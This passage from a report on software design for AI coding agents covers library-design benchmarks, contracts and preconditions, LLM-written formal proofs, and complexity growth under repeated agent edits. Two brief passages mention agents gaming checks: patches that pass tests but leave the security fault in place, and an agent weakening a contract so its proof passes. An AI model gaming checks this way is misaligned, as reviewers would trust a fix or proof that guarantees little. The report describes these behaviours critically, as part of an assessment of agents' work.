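These shares are all rough, because a single agent, GPT-5.6 Luna, audited each program once and nobody compared its answers with human judgements. The agent also worked out the best way to use each library by reasoning, without running the code. A separate analysis by the researchers supports the overall pattern. They examined 13,562 lines in which user agents had rebuilt something that belonged in a library, and in 41% the library already had the function but it was broken or hard to find.

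Agents can also overlook functions in good libraries. In one problem that used tantivy, a human-written search library, GPT-5.6 Luna at its lowest reasoning setting looked for a function that reduces words to their stems. It read only the first 100 lines of its search results, concluded that tantivy had no such function, and scored 0. In all six attempts at higher settings, the model found the function and scored between 79 and 96.

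Orlanski and colleagues then tried to improve the designs by giving GPT-6 Astra more guidance. It had to start by writing ten to fifteen short programs of the kind a user would most like to write, calling functions that didn't exist yet, and then build the library that made them work. Next, it gave fresh agents only a task and the library's documentation, and changed the library wherever they guessed a name wrong or wrote more code than planned. This raised the score from 44.1 to 46.4, just below the human-written libraries, and raised the cost of design from $4.51 to $8.24. The gain came from shorter programs, while correctness fell slightly. The experiment tested the instructions only together, so it can't show which of them helped.

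### Librarian: finding a library in existing code

Agents that edit an existing system often face a different problem, in which several programs already contain similar code that belongs in one place. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (Kovačič, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this called Librarian. It groups similar programs in threes and has a language model, o4-mini, propose eight ways of rewriting each group around shared functions. Librarian rejects any version that passes fewer tests than the original, then keeps the remaining version with the shortest description length.

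Description length measures how much information a language model would need to reproduce the code. For a library *L* and rewritten programs *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on, it is:

−log p(*L*) − Σ log p(*P*ᵢ | *L*)

The first term is the library's score, and the second is the score of each program for a model that has already read the library. Short, predictable code has a low total. A shared function lowers the total only if it reduces the second term by more than it adds to the first. This resembles Ousterhout's comparison of functionality with interface.

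On collections of 30 programming-contest solutions, Librarian cut the description length by 47%, and the programs passed 90.67% of their tests, about six points more than before. It wrote about ten shared functions per collection, and programs called each five times on average. But 38% of the functions were used only once, so they added something to learn without removing any duplication.

General coding agents did worse. On the same kind of collection, Codex with o4-mini reduced the description length by 17%, but its programs passed only 74% of their tests. Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet increased the description length by 7%. When agents had to create a shared library for whole codebases, the description length increased in every reported case, by 20% to 80% for large codebases and up to ninefold for one collection of small ones. Sometimes Claude Code wrote a library, imported it, and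 then rewrote the same functions instead of using it.

These models are well over a year old, and Opus 5.5's results suggest that agents have become much better at designing libraries. But the tasks are too different to compare directly, because LibraryDesignBench starts from an empty folder and doesn't ask agents to move existing code into a library. Agents in both studies failed to use libraries that were already there.

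### Whether a good interface for agents is also good for people

Neither benchmark tests whether a person understands the interface. LibraryDesignBench includes a complexity measure designed for human readers, but applies it to the programs built with a library, not to the library's functions or documentation. This is a large gap for a team that plans to read interfaces instead of code. Other evidence on whether agents and people need the same things from an interface is mostly indirect.

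The human-written libraries are one reason to think that interfaces designed for people also suit agents. Agents wrote much simpler programs with these libraries than without a library, and only Opus 5.5 clearly did better. But agents also know these libraries from training, an advantage that a team's own modules won't have. When GPT-5.6 Luna received only a minimal instruction to use the library, it never opened the library's files in 24% of attempts, and 92% of the programs from those attempts still used the library from memory.

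Two studies of code quality also suggest an overlap between code that is easy for people to work with and code that is easy for AI models to work with. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) asked language models to improve the structure of 5,000 short Python programs without changing what the programs do. Five medium-sized models broke a program roughly 15% to 30% less often if its original code was "healthy" according to CodeHealth, a score based on how hard code is for people to understand. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the difference was not statistically significant, and Claude Code broke about 5% of programs whether or not the original code was healthy.

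*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) compared clean and messy versions of six codebases, with both versions of each codebase behaving the same. Claude Code did equally well on both, but with the clean versions it processed 7% to 8% less text and returned to files it had already edited 34% less often. Code that is hard for people to work with therefore seems to cause capable agents some extra work but few extra failures. Both studies come from companies that sell tools for measuring code quality, and both concern the code inside modules more than the interfaces between them.

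Kovačič and colleagues had four judges compare pairs of rewritten programs, together with the shared functions, for 19 examples. Description length matched the judges' preferences better than two other measures did. However, all four judges had co-written the study, and choosing the better of two designs doesn't require predicting what either will do.

*From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) argues that people tolerate ambiguous interfaces and undocumented assumptions because they can work out what is missing, while agents often fail. *A Decade in a Day* (2026) argues that agents using desktop applications have to interpret screens meant for people or combine low-level functions meant for developers. If these arguments are right, interfaces for agents should state more of what is now unwritten. That would help people too, although they would have more to read.

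The guidance that improved GPT-6 Astra's libraries separates the two further. It includes the line "Humans do not need to understand this library at all, only agents", and recommends a large, flat collection of functions that each do a whole task in one call. The resulting libraries shared fewer function names with the human-written ones (13.4%, down from 19.4%) and helped agents write shorter programs. Nobody checked whether people found them harder to understand. Some of the advice, such as providing examples that run, would probably help people too.

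But a flat collection of functions suits someone who needs only one of them, while a person overseeing a system may need to know about all of them. Suppose Data had forty functions, each returning e-mails in the form that some task requires. An agent working on Train could search for the right one and call it. A team member who wanted to be sure that no held-out e-mail reaches Train would have to check what all forty return.

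## Contracts: stating what a module promises

A contract is a written statement of what callers must ensure before they use a module and what the module then guarantees. It states the informal parts of an interface precisely enough to reason about them. These parts include the default settings that agents overlooked in LibraryDesignBench.

### Preconditions, postconditions and invariants

A precondition is something that must be true when a caller uses a function. A postcondition is something the function guarantees when it finishes, provided the precondition was true at the start. An invariant is a condition that is true before and after every call.

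Liskov and Wing (1994), in *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping*, describe a "bag" of whole numbers with a limit on how many it can hold. The function *put* adds a number, and its precondition is that the bag has room for one more. The function *get* removes a number and returns it. Its precondition is that the bag isn't empty, and its postcondition is that the number was in the bag and the bag now holds one fewer copy of it. The invariant is that the bag never holds more numbers than its limit. The contract doesn't specify which number *get* removes, so whoever implements the bag can choose.

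The computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced a notation for such statements in 1969. A Hoare triple has the form

{P} C {Q}

and means that if P is true before the code C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. For example, {x = 5} x := x + 1 {x = 6} is a true triple. A triple guarantees nothing if P is false or if C never finishes. An endless loop therefore satisfies any triple, and a team that needs its result within an hour has to state that separately.

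Triples can be joined without reading the code they describe. If {P} A {Q} and {Q} B {R} are both true, then running A followed by B takes the program from P to R. The two middle conditions can differ, as long as A's postcondition implies B's precondition.

Bertrand Meyer built preconditions, postconditions and invariants into the programming language Eiffel and named the approach "design by contract". As in a business contract, each side has obligations and benefits. The caller is at fault if the precondition is false when it makes the call, and the module is at fault if the precondition is true but the postcondition is not met. For a team whose agents maintain separate modules, this shows which module to repair.

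### A contract for splitting 1,000 e-mails

Suppose the team tries its pipeline on a sample of 1,000 e-mails, numbered 1 to 1,000. Data splits them into 800 for training and 200 for testing. Call the list of training records T and the list of held-out test records H. A hurried contract might fix only the sizes:

- T has 800 entries and H has 200.

Data satisfies this contract if T contains records 1 to 800 and H contains records 1 to 200. Every test e-mail is then also a training e-mail, and the last 200 e-mails are in neither list. Memorization alone could bring the score close to 100%, even if the model labelled only 70% of new e-mails correctly. The contract is therefore too weak to be useful, even though the code satisfies it.

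The team therefore adds two conditions:

- Disjointness: no record is in both T and H.
- Full coverage: each of the 1,000 records is in T or H.

Specifying only the sizes and disjointness would leave a gap, because lists can contain repeats. T could be record 1 repeated 800 times and H record 2 repeated 200 times. Full coverage rules this out, since 1,000 entries can include all 1,000 records only if each record appears exactly once. Coverage and the sizes together also imply disjointness. Disjointness is still worth stating, because Evaluate relies on it and it would no longer follow if the team changed the sizes to total more than 1,000.

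Evaluate's precondition is that Train has not fitted the model to any record in H. Its postcondition is that it returns the share of H that the model labels correctly. To show that the precondition is true, the team also needs Train's contract. Call the records that Train uses for fitting F. Train guarantees that F contains only records from T, and that H stays unchanged. The argument is then short:

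1. Every record in F is in T, by Train's contract.
2. No record in T is in H, by Data's contract.
3. So no record in F is in H, which is Evaluate's precondition.

Evaluate can now guarantee a score on records that the model has never seen. Under the contract that fixed only the sizes, nothing would support line 2. Train's guarantee about H matters too, because the lists could be disjoint when Data finishes but overlap by the time Evaluate starts. Liskov and Wing handle this with a "modifies" clause, which lists everything a function may change. Anything not listed must stay unchanged.

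### What a replacement may change

When an agent rewrites Data, the team can use the existing contract to decide whether the new version is acceptable. Liskov and Wing worked out the rule for object-oriented languages, in which a program written for one type of object may receive an object of a more specific type, called a subtype. They require that any property one can prove about objects of the original type is also true of objects of the subtype. For each function, this means:

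old precondition ⇒ new precondition

new postcondition ⇒ old postcondition

The arrow means "implies". To replace the old version safely, the new version must accept every call that the old one accepted and keep every guarantee that the old one made. It must also preserve the invariants and any stated limits on how the data may change, such as a rule that a bag's maximum size stays fixed.

By this rule, a stack, which always returns the number added most recently, can replace a bag, because callers of a bag could never rely on getting a particular number. A stack can't replace a queue, which returns the oldest number first. Both could have functions called *put* and *get* with identical signatures, so a tool that compares only signatures would accept a stack in place of a queue.

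The same reasoning applies to a new implementation behind an old interface. Here are four changes an agent might make to Data:

| Change to Data | Demands | Guarantees | Safe for callers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits the records with a faster method | The same | The same | Yes |
| Also keeps e-mails with identical text in one group | The same | More | Yes |
| Stops with an error if an e-mail has no customer number | More | The same | No |
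| Drops 30 unreadable e-mails and splits the remaining 970 | The same | Less | No |

Dropping the unreadable e-mails might be an improvement, but the agent can't treat it as an internal change. The sizes and coverage condition in the contract are no longer true, so someone has to revise the contract and check every module that relies on it. The faster method requires no work outside Data unless another module depends on behaviour that isn't in the contract.

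The rule matters more when agents rewrite internals freely, because a rewrite can pass its tests and still change what the code does. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious security faults in real software. They counted a repair as successful only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing the application's behaviour. Few repairs succeeded. Some added fragile checks that passed the tests but left the underlying cause unfixed, and others subtly changed how the application behaved.

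The researchers chose complex faults and varied how correct and complete the information in their prompts was, so the low success rate isn't a good estimate for routine edits by newer models. The subtle changes are more relevant here. Tests can detect a change in behaviour only if someone has decided which behaviour must stay the same, and a postcondition records that decision.

### Ariane 5

A module can also fail because an assumption that was correct when its programmers made it no longer holds. On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket crashed about 40 seconds after take-off, at a cost of roughly $500 million. In *Put it in the contract*, Jézéquel and Meyer (1997) blame the reuse of a software module from the Ariane 4's inertial reference system, which tracks the rocket's movement and orientation.

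The module converted a 64-bit number, related to the rocket's horizontal motion, into a 16-bit integer, which can hold only much smaller values. Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory from Ariane 4, and the number became too large to convert. The failed conversion raised an exception, a signal that an operation has gone wrong, and no code handled it, so the software and the on-board computers crashed. The calculation had no purpose after lift-off, but engineers let it run for 50 seconds after the start of flight mode because restarting it after a late pause in the countdown could take hours.

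The engineers knew that such conversions could fail, and they protected four of them. They left three unprotected to save processing time, after an analysis showed, correctly for Ariane 4, that those values would always fit. The 16-bit limit appeared in an obscure part of a document but not in the code. Jézéquel and Meyer call this a "reuse specification error". The module had a precondition that nobody had stated where the next users would look. Jézéquel and Meyer think that a language and method with built-in contracts would "probably" have prevented the crash.

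Ken Garlington disputed this in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, and there is good reason to doubt that a contract alone would have been enough. If the software had checked the precondition during the flight, the check would have failed at the same moment as the conversion, and the software would still have needed a sensible way to handle the failure. A check during ground tests would have helped only if the tests used Ariane 5's trajectory, and those tests would have exposed the overflow even without a contract.

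The remaining possibility is that an engineer would have read the precondition and compared it with the new trajectory. In an online discussion, Meyer and Gillon (2000) disagreed about how likely this was. Meyer argued that Eiffel programmers almost always reuse a module through its contract, including its preconditions. Gillon objected that the Ariane engineers had reused the inertial reference system as a unit, without choosing its software separately. Engineers who install a finished unit have little reason to read a precondition deep inside its code.

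Jézéquel replied to Garlington that the article was much less ambitious than its critics supposed. Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld (1998) reviewed the dispute and judged Jézéquel and Meyer's argument "fundamentally mistaken" and Garlington's criticism broadly correct. But Ladkin's own reasoning led him to a conclusion close to Jézéquel and Meyer's. The objections suggest that a precondition has to appear on the interface of whatever people actually reuse, and that a person or a tool has to check it whenever the surroundings change.

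### Four ways to check a contract

Programmers can check code against a contract with types, run-time assertions, property-based tests or machine-checked proofs. Going down the table, the checks generally cover more and cost more:

| Check | What it can establish about Data | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Types | On every run, Data returns two lists of record numbers | Writing type annotations |
| Run-time assertions | In this run, the lists have the right sizes, don't overlap and cover every record | A little time in every run, and a plan for what happens on failure |
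| Property-based tests | The same conditions were true for hundreds of generated inputs | Writing general conditions and a generator of realistic inputs |
| Machine-checked proof | The conditions are true for every input that satisfies the precondition | A formal specification, and a proof often many times longer than the code |

A type is a category of value, such as an integer or a list of text. A type checker examines the code without running it and finds places where the categories don't match. This takes little effort and covers every run, but Liskov and Wing point out that it captures only a small part of a program's correctness. For example, a split that puts all 200 test e-mails in the training group has the same type as a correct one, so a type checker would accept both.

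A run-time assertion is a line of code that stops the program if a condition is false. Three such lines would cover Data's whole contract. Because they check the real e-mails, they may be enough for the team to trust that today's two lists don't overlap, but they can't show that tomorrow's lists will be correct. Assertions are less suitable where stopping is dangerous, as in a rocket, or where the check takes longer than the work. For example, a program can find an item in a sorted list of a million entries in about 20 steps, but needs about a million steps to confirm the list is sorted.

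In property-based testing, a programmer states a condition that should always be true, and a tool generates many inputs to find one that violates it. For Data, the tool might try an empty file, or a file with only one e-mail, which can't be split 80/20. Anthropic built an agent that infers such conditions itself. It found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, three widely used Python packages, and the developers have fixed several. People first had to confirm the bugs by hand, because an agent can also infer a condition that the code was never meant to satisfy.

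Many tests can pass and still miss a rare fault. If one generated input in 1,000 triggers the fault, 100 independent tests have about a 10% chance of finding it, and 1,000 tests have a 63% chance.

A machine-checked proof covers every permitted input. The programmer writes the contract in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker confirms every step of an argument that the code satisfies the contract. This used to be too expensive for most software. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines to verify 8,700 lines of code. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that the proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler itself.

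Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that proofs suit language models unusually well. If a model invents a false step, the checker rejects the proof and the model tries again. Nobody needs to read the proof, but someone has to read the contract, since a checker will accept a correct proof that T has 800 entries and H has 200 even if the contract should have required something else.

### How well models prove, combine and write contracts

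Models have become good at proving that code satisfies a contract someone else has written. *DafnyBench* (2024) tests this in Dafny, a programming language with built-in contracts and an automatic verifier. The verifier often needs hints, such as a condition that stays true throughout a loop. The benchmark removes the hints from existing programs and asks models to restore them. Claude 3 Opus succeeded on about 68% of the programs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that when the test was repeated with newer models, the best one succeeded on about 89%, and about 96% of the programs were solved by at least one model.

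The results on larger systems are also good. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) contains 849 proof tasks from nine projects written in Rust. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 94% of them, at an average of $13.70 and 15 minutes per task, while the older o4-mini completed 41% at best. Opus 4.5 also completed 87% of 460 tasks given without the lemmas, the intermediate results that a longer proof builds on, but the average rose to $52 and 31 minutes. These figures don't show whether the model could have decided what to prove.

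Proving that contracts work together is harder than proving each one separately. Suppose an agent proves that Data returns lists of the right sizes, and then turns to Evaluate. The proof about Data is correct, but the agent can't use it to prove that the test e-mails are new to the model. It has to go back and strengthen Data's contract to support Evaluate, a function that Data never calls.

The benchmark DafnyComp tests this ability with synthetic programs made of several functions, whose contracts have to reflect how the functions work together. *Re:Form* (2025) explains that DafnyComp was created after training on an older benchmark, DafnyBench, raised a model's score so much that it was doubtful whether DafnyBench still measured general ability. *Local success does not compose* reports that, in 2025 tests, models' success on individual functions did not carry over to DafnyComp's programs.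 Models have improved greatly since then, so the result is better evidence that this is a separate skill than that current models lack it.

*Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026) has more recent figures for contracts in ordinary English. Its system, NLForge, has a model summarise the conditions and effects of each function, then uses those summaries to look for memory errors in the rest of the program. The researchers compared this with a method that doesn't combine summaries, on one collection of 897 test cases with an error and 814 without:

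| Model | False alarms without combining | False alarms with combining | Errors missed without combining | Errors missed with combining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 153 | 96 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 63 | 137 | 44 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 307 | 183 | 4 | 25 |

Only Sonnet clearly benefited. Qwen missed fewer errors but raised more than twice as many false alarms, while Gemini missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. The researchers warn that when a summary omits a condition, combining summaries can amplify the mistake. A person who reasons from interface pages faces the same risk.

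Writing a formal contract from a description in words has been harder still. TLA+ is a language for specifying how a system may behave over time. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 25 open models on writing specifications for 26 systems. With the most successful of four prompting methods, 26.6% of the specifications had valid syntax. Only one method produced any that passed a model checker, a tool that searches the system's possible states for violations. With that method, 8.6% passed. GPT-5, tested separately, passed on 26.9%. TLA+ is rare in training data and GPT-5 is more than a year old, so current models may do much better.

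*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) observes that when verification fails, it is often unclear whether the specification was wrong or the model couldn't find a proof, and its experiments try to separate the two causes. Verification can also succeed with a bad contract, because weaker postconditions are easier to prove. An agent that writes both the contract and the proof could get a passing result by leaving the difficult part out of the contract.

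The team can find weak contracts by checking them against deliberately faulty code. It could ask an agent for a version of Data that puts records 1 to 200 in both groups, another that repeats a single record, and another that loses the last 200. Any faulty version that satisfies the contract reveals a missing condition. The method takes little effort, but it finds only the gaps that the chosen faults expose.

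### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem showed that Claude could write machine-checked proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests widely used software by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to make it crash. The work took a few weeks, and Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof, by the count in Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

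EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs based on existing fuzz tests, small programs that pass an input to some of a library's functions. The researchers turned the expected outcome of each test into a formal statement, and Claude wrote proofs that the proof checker Rocq accepted. The proofs show that each of 239 such programs exits normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

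The statement also applies only when each program runs as a single thread, with its libraries built into one file, on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory. The proof uses a mathematical model of the processor and of the Linux operating system. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and combine them with a different version of the standard C library. Where Claude patched bugs it found along the way, the proof is about the repaired code, so it doesn't protect people who still use the old version.

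This is much stronger evidence than fuzzing, which can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. But the contract is weak in the same way as the one that fixed only the sizes of Data's two lists. A program that ignored its input and exited would satisfy it, and an image library could pass while decoding every picture in the wrong colours. The proofs also cover only the calls that each test program makes, so another program that calls the same functions in a different order has no such guarantee.

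Another project has begun to address the choice of processor. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof about a complete program on an x86 processor with glibc, the standard C library of most Linux systems. Using glibc makes such a proof harder. Its routine for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps on the processor the team studied, compared with 14 instructions and four jumps in the simpler library used for RISC-V.

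Leip's statement lists its assumptions, which include a particular processor, an operating system that never refuses a request for memory, and no outside interference with the program. The statement also permits a crash while glibc is starting up. The proof doesn't check whether a new machine meets these assumptions, but someone moving the program can compare the new machine with the list. The Ariane engineers could not do this from their code.

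Proofs can also cover what a program is for. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code verified security properties of libsignal, the software behind the encrypted messenger Signal (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, *AlphaProof Code*, 2026). One is forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals today's keys still can't read earlier messages. An insecure messenger could run for years without crashing, so this contract is much more informative than a guarantee against crashes. The proofs apply to a small test program for one-to-one messages, not to all of libsignal (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

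The agents in this project wrote the proofs by themselves, but people guided the agent that wrote the specifications. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a formal description of the processor. Anyone checking the result therefore has much less to review than the full proofs, but the trusted lines still outnumber the 20,000 lines of code in the whole e-mail pipeline. Other projects can reuse the description of the processor, but each new program needs its own specification, and someone has to judge whether it is strong enough.

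## What happens to structure as agents keep editing

An interface page describes a module as it was when someone last checked it. Agents keep editing the code after that, perhaps hundreds of times, so a team that reads only the pages needs to know whether the code still matches them. Several studies report that agents' code "erodes" under repeated editing, but they don't all use the word in the same sense, and only one sense concerns module boundaries.

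### Erosion, drift and concentration

In *Foundations for the Study of Software Architecture* (1992), Perry and Wolf give two reasons why systems become harder to change as they age. One is architectural erosion, in which programmers violate the architecture, like a builder removing a load-bearing wall. The other is architectural drift, which they attribute to "insensitivity about the architecture". Programmers put code wherever is convenient, without breaking any rule, and the intended structure gradually becomes hard to see. Perry and Wolf associate erosion with disasters and drift with systems that are hard to adapt. Drift also makes erosion more likely, because programmers can easily violate an architecture they can no longer see.

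Both can happen in the e-mail pipeline. Suppose an agent working on Report needs to tidy customers' names for a table, so it writes a function, tidy_name(), in Report. Cleaning is supposed to be Data's job, but no dependency rule forbids the function, so this is drift. A month later, another agent needs to tidy names while loading the e-mails. It finds tidy_name() and imports it into Data. This breaks the rule "Data must not import Report", so it is boundary erosion. The second agent was avoiding duplicate code, which is normally a good habit, and it would have had no reason to break the rule if the first agent had put the function in Data.

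Complexity concentration is the share of a program's branching logic held in its most complex functions. SlopCodeBench, the best-known benchmark of repeated editing by agents, calls this "structural erosion", but it need not involve module boundaries. A function inside the Data module can become too complex to follow while Data still does everything its interface page describes. Modules could also all come to import one another while every function stays short.

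### What one import does to the pipeline

Propagation cost measures how widely a change could spread through a system's dependencies. MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the Duality between Product and Organizational Architectures*, calculate it as the share of all ordered pairs of parts in which the first depends on the second, directly or through other parts. Each part counts as depending on itself. The result is the average share of the system that a change to a randomly chosen part could affect.

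The pipeline's four modules form 16 ordered pairs. Data depends only on itself, Train on itself and Data, and so on up to Report, which depends on all four. After Data imports tidy_name() from Report, the chain becomes a loop, and every module depends on every other:

| Module | Modules it depends on, with itself | After Data imports Report |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 1 | 4 |
| Train | 2 | 4 |
| Evaluate | 3 | 4 |
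| Report | 4 | 4 |
| Propagation cost | 10 of 16 (62.5%) | 16 of 16 (100%) |

A single line of code has raised the propagation cost from 62.5% to 100%. Nobody can now test Data without the other three modules, and an agent that reorganises the charts could stop the e-mails from loading. The team can repair this with an almost equally small change, by moving tidy_name() into a fifth module that both Data and Report may import. The counts then become 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, or 15 of 25 pairs (60%).

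The pipeline's propagation cost of 62.5% is higher than those of the systems that MacCormack and colleagues measured, which ranged from about 7% for the operating system Linux to 54% for a commercial spreadsheet. Part of the difference arises because self-pairs alone make up 25% in a system of four modules, but less than 1% in the systems in the study, which have hundreds or thousands of source files. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing the pipeline with its own earlier version. The arrangement of dependencies matters more than their number. An open-source spreadsheet in the study had slightly more direct dependencies for its size than the commercial one, but its propagation cost was only 24%.

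Propagation cost doesn't detect every broken rule. In the earlier example of boundary erosion, Evaluate read Data's file of held-out records directly. Evaluate already depends on Data through Train, so propagation cost stays at 10 of 16 even if a tool detects the new connection. It also counts every change that could spread, including many that a good interface would stop. Propagation cost can reveal a loop, but a team still needs its list of permitted dependencies.

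### Patching the largest function

SlopCodeBench's measure of complexity concentration starts with cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. For most code this is one more than the number of decisions, such as "if" conditions and loops. The benchmark then gives each function a "mass":

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Concentration is the share of the total mass that belongs to functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10.

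Suppose Data has three functions. The largest, which splits the e-mails, has a complexity of 12 and 100 lines, so its mass is 12 × √100 = 120. The other two have complexities of 4 and 3 and lengths of 25 and 16 lines, so their masses are 20 and 12. Only the largest is above the threshold, so the concentration is 120/152, or 79%.

The team now asks an agent to keep all of a customer's e-mails in the same group, which takes two more decisions. The agent can add them to the largest function, or write a separate function of 25 lines:

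| Version of Data | Mass above the threshold | Total mass | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 120 | 152 | 79% |
| Largest function patched (complexity 14, 121 lines) | 154 | 186 | 83% |
| Separate function added (complexity 3, 25 lines) | 120 | 167 | 72% |

Both versions may pass the same tests, and both leave the propagation cost at 62.5% because the change is entirely inside Data. Someone who reads only the interface pages would see no difference, but the patched function is harder for the next editor of Data to change safely.

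The threshold can exaggerate an improvement. If an agent split the original large function into two with complexities of 6 and 7, the concentration would fall from 79% to zero, even though Data would make the same decisions as before.

### SlopCodeBench

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) tests what happens when agents repeatedly extend their own code. The benchmark has 36 problems, divided into 196 checkpoints. At a problem's first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later checkpoint, it receives a new specification and its existing code, but not its earlier conversation. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent chooses all the functions and modules. It never sees the tests.

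In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. The first version handles plain-text searches of Python files. Later checkpoints add, in order, two more languages, searches based on code structure, automatic corrections, and another three languages. An agent that writes Python-specific code throughout the first version has to rework much of it at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth. The problem tests design decisions in a way that a single task can't, because the agent has to build on its own earlier code.

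The researchers ran 15 models with a prompt that asked only for a program that meets the specification. A checkpoint counted as solved if the program passed its tests and all the tests from earlier checkpoints. No agent solved every checkpoint of any problem, and the best, GPT 5.5, solved 14.8% of checkpoints. Complexity concentration rose between the first and last checkpoints in 77% of runs. The average number of highly complex functions in a program grew from 3.6 to 23.7.

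In a problem called forge, a program manages shared resources through typed commands. The main function in Opus 4.7's solution grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its cyclomatic complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version used a standard Python library to read the options after a command. By the last, the agent had replaced the library with a hand-written loop. The loop had two nearly identical branches for each of seven options (for example, one for "--role admin" and one for "--role=admin"), although a short helper function could have handled all seven.

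For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 Python projects on GitHub, from hobby code to major frameworks. Concentration averaged 34% in these projects and 68% in the agents' programs, and it differed little between obscure and famous projects. Concentration rose over time in 53% of the 196 human projects with a reported trend. The typical human project gained 0.5 percentage points from one sampled commit to the next, while the agents' programs gained 2.6 points per checkpoint.

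The difference in level is large, but the difference in speed is harder to interpret. An agent's step adds features to a program that may be only a few steps old, while the interval between two sampled commits could cover a day's work or several years'. The programs also differ. Many of the benchmark's problems are command-line tools, whose code for interpreting options and choosing what to run tends to collect branches whoever writes it. Nobody gave human programmers the 15 models' problems under the same conditions.

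It is also unclear how much the concentration harmed the agents' later work. It had almost no correlation with whether an agent passed the tests at the next checkpoint (−0.02) and only a weak one with that checkpoint's cost (0.17). The number of lines of code correlated more strongly with both (−0.21 and 0.50). Rising concentration therefore suggests that the code will be unpleasant to read, but it is weak evidence that the next change will fail.

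The benchmark measures functions but not module boundaries. Measuring boundaries would be hard because the agents choose their own modules and have no written rules to break. Detecting boundary erosion takes a different kind of study, such as the studies that check real commits for rule violations or an experiment that followed sixty successive changes.

### Asking for cleaner code

Three of the models repeated the benchmark with two more demanding prompts. The "anti-slop" prompt told them to avoid overlong functions, heavy nesting, long chains of conditions and several other bad habits. The "plan-first" prompt asked for a plan and a simple solution, followed by a clean-up. Both lowered the average concentration a great deal:

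| Model | Basic prompt | Anti-slop | Plan-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 64% | 42% | 55% |
| GPT 5.4 | 51% | 28% | 39% |
| GPT 5.5 | 49% | 21% | 29% |

With the anti-slop prompt, GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5 were below the human average of 34%, so the agents could write less concentrated code when asked.

The trend was harder to change. Only GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt finished its runs with better code than it started with. In the other cases, quality still declined from checkpoint to checkpoint. If that continued in a longer project, a good start would only delay poor quality. At the agents' average rate of 2.6 points per checkpoint, a program would go from 21% to 34% in about five checkpoints.

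GPT 5.5 solved fewer checkpoints with the two prompts that produced cleaner code. It solved 14.8% with the basic prompt, 9.2% with anti-slop and 8.2% with plan-first. The effect on the other two models was smaller. On average, the two prompts also made each checkpoint 12% more expensive.

### Newer agents

Newer models are on the benchmark's public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*. In late November 2026 it included these results:

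| Model | Effort setting | Complexity concentration | Checkpoints solved | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 46.7% | 13.3% | $7.91 |
| Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 49.5% | 12.8% | $4.17 |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 70.0% | 14.3% | $0.99 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 55.9% | 16.3% | $3.87 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 70.1% | 14.8% | $1.33 |
| GPT 6 Sol | Extra high | 75.4% | 13.3% | $2.64 |
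| GPT 5.5 | High | 49.4% | 14.8% | $1.51 |

On this evidence, models have not clearly become better at spreading out complexity. GPT-6 Astra concentrates complexity more than the older GPT 5.5 at both settings, and all the rows are above the human average. Effort matters about as much as the choice of model. At extra-high effort, Opus 5.5's concentration is 20 points lower than at medium, but it costs about four times as much and solves slightly fewer checkpoints.

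The rows are not fully comparable, because the leaderboard doesn't label the prompts. It has three entries for GPT 5.4 with the same effort setting and Codex version, at 28%, 39% and 51%. These match the three prompts in the paper, so changing only the prompt can change a model's result by more than 20 points. The leaderboard also shows only average levels, so it doesn't show whether the newest models' code still gets worse from one checkpoint to the next.

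They have improved on another of the benchmark's measures, verbosity, which is the share of lines that are duplicated or match known wasteful patterns. It is 32% for GPT 5.5, 24% for Opus 5.5 at extra-high effort and 16% for GPT-6 Astra at the same setting. The human projects averaged 19%.

### Building on an agent's code

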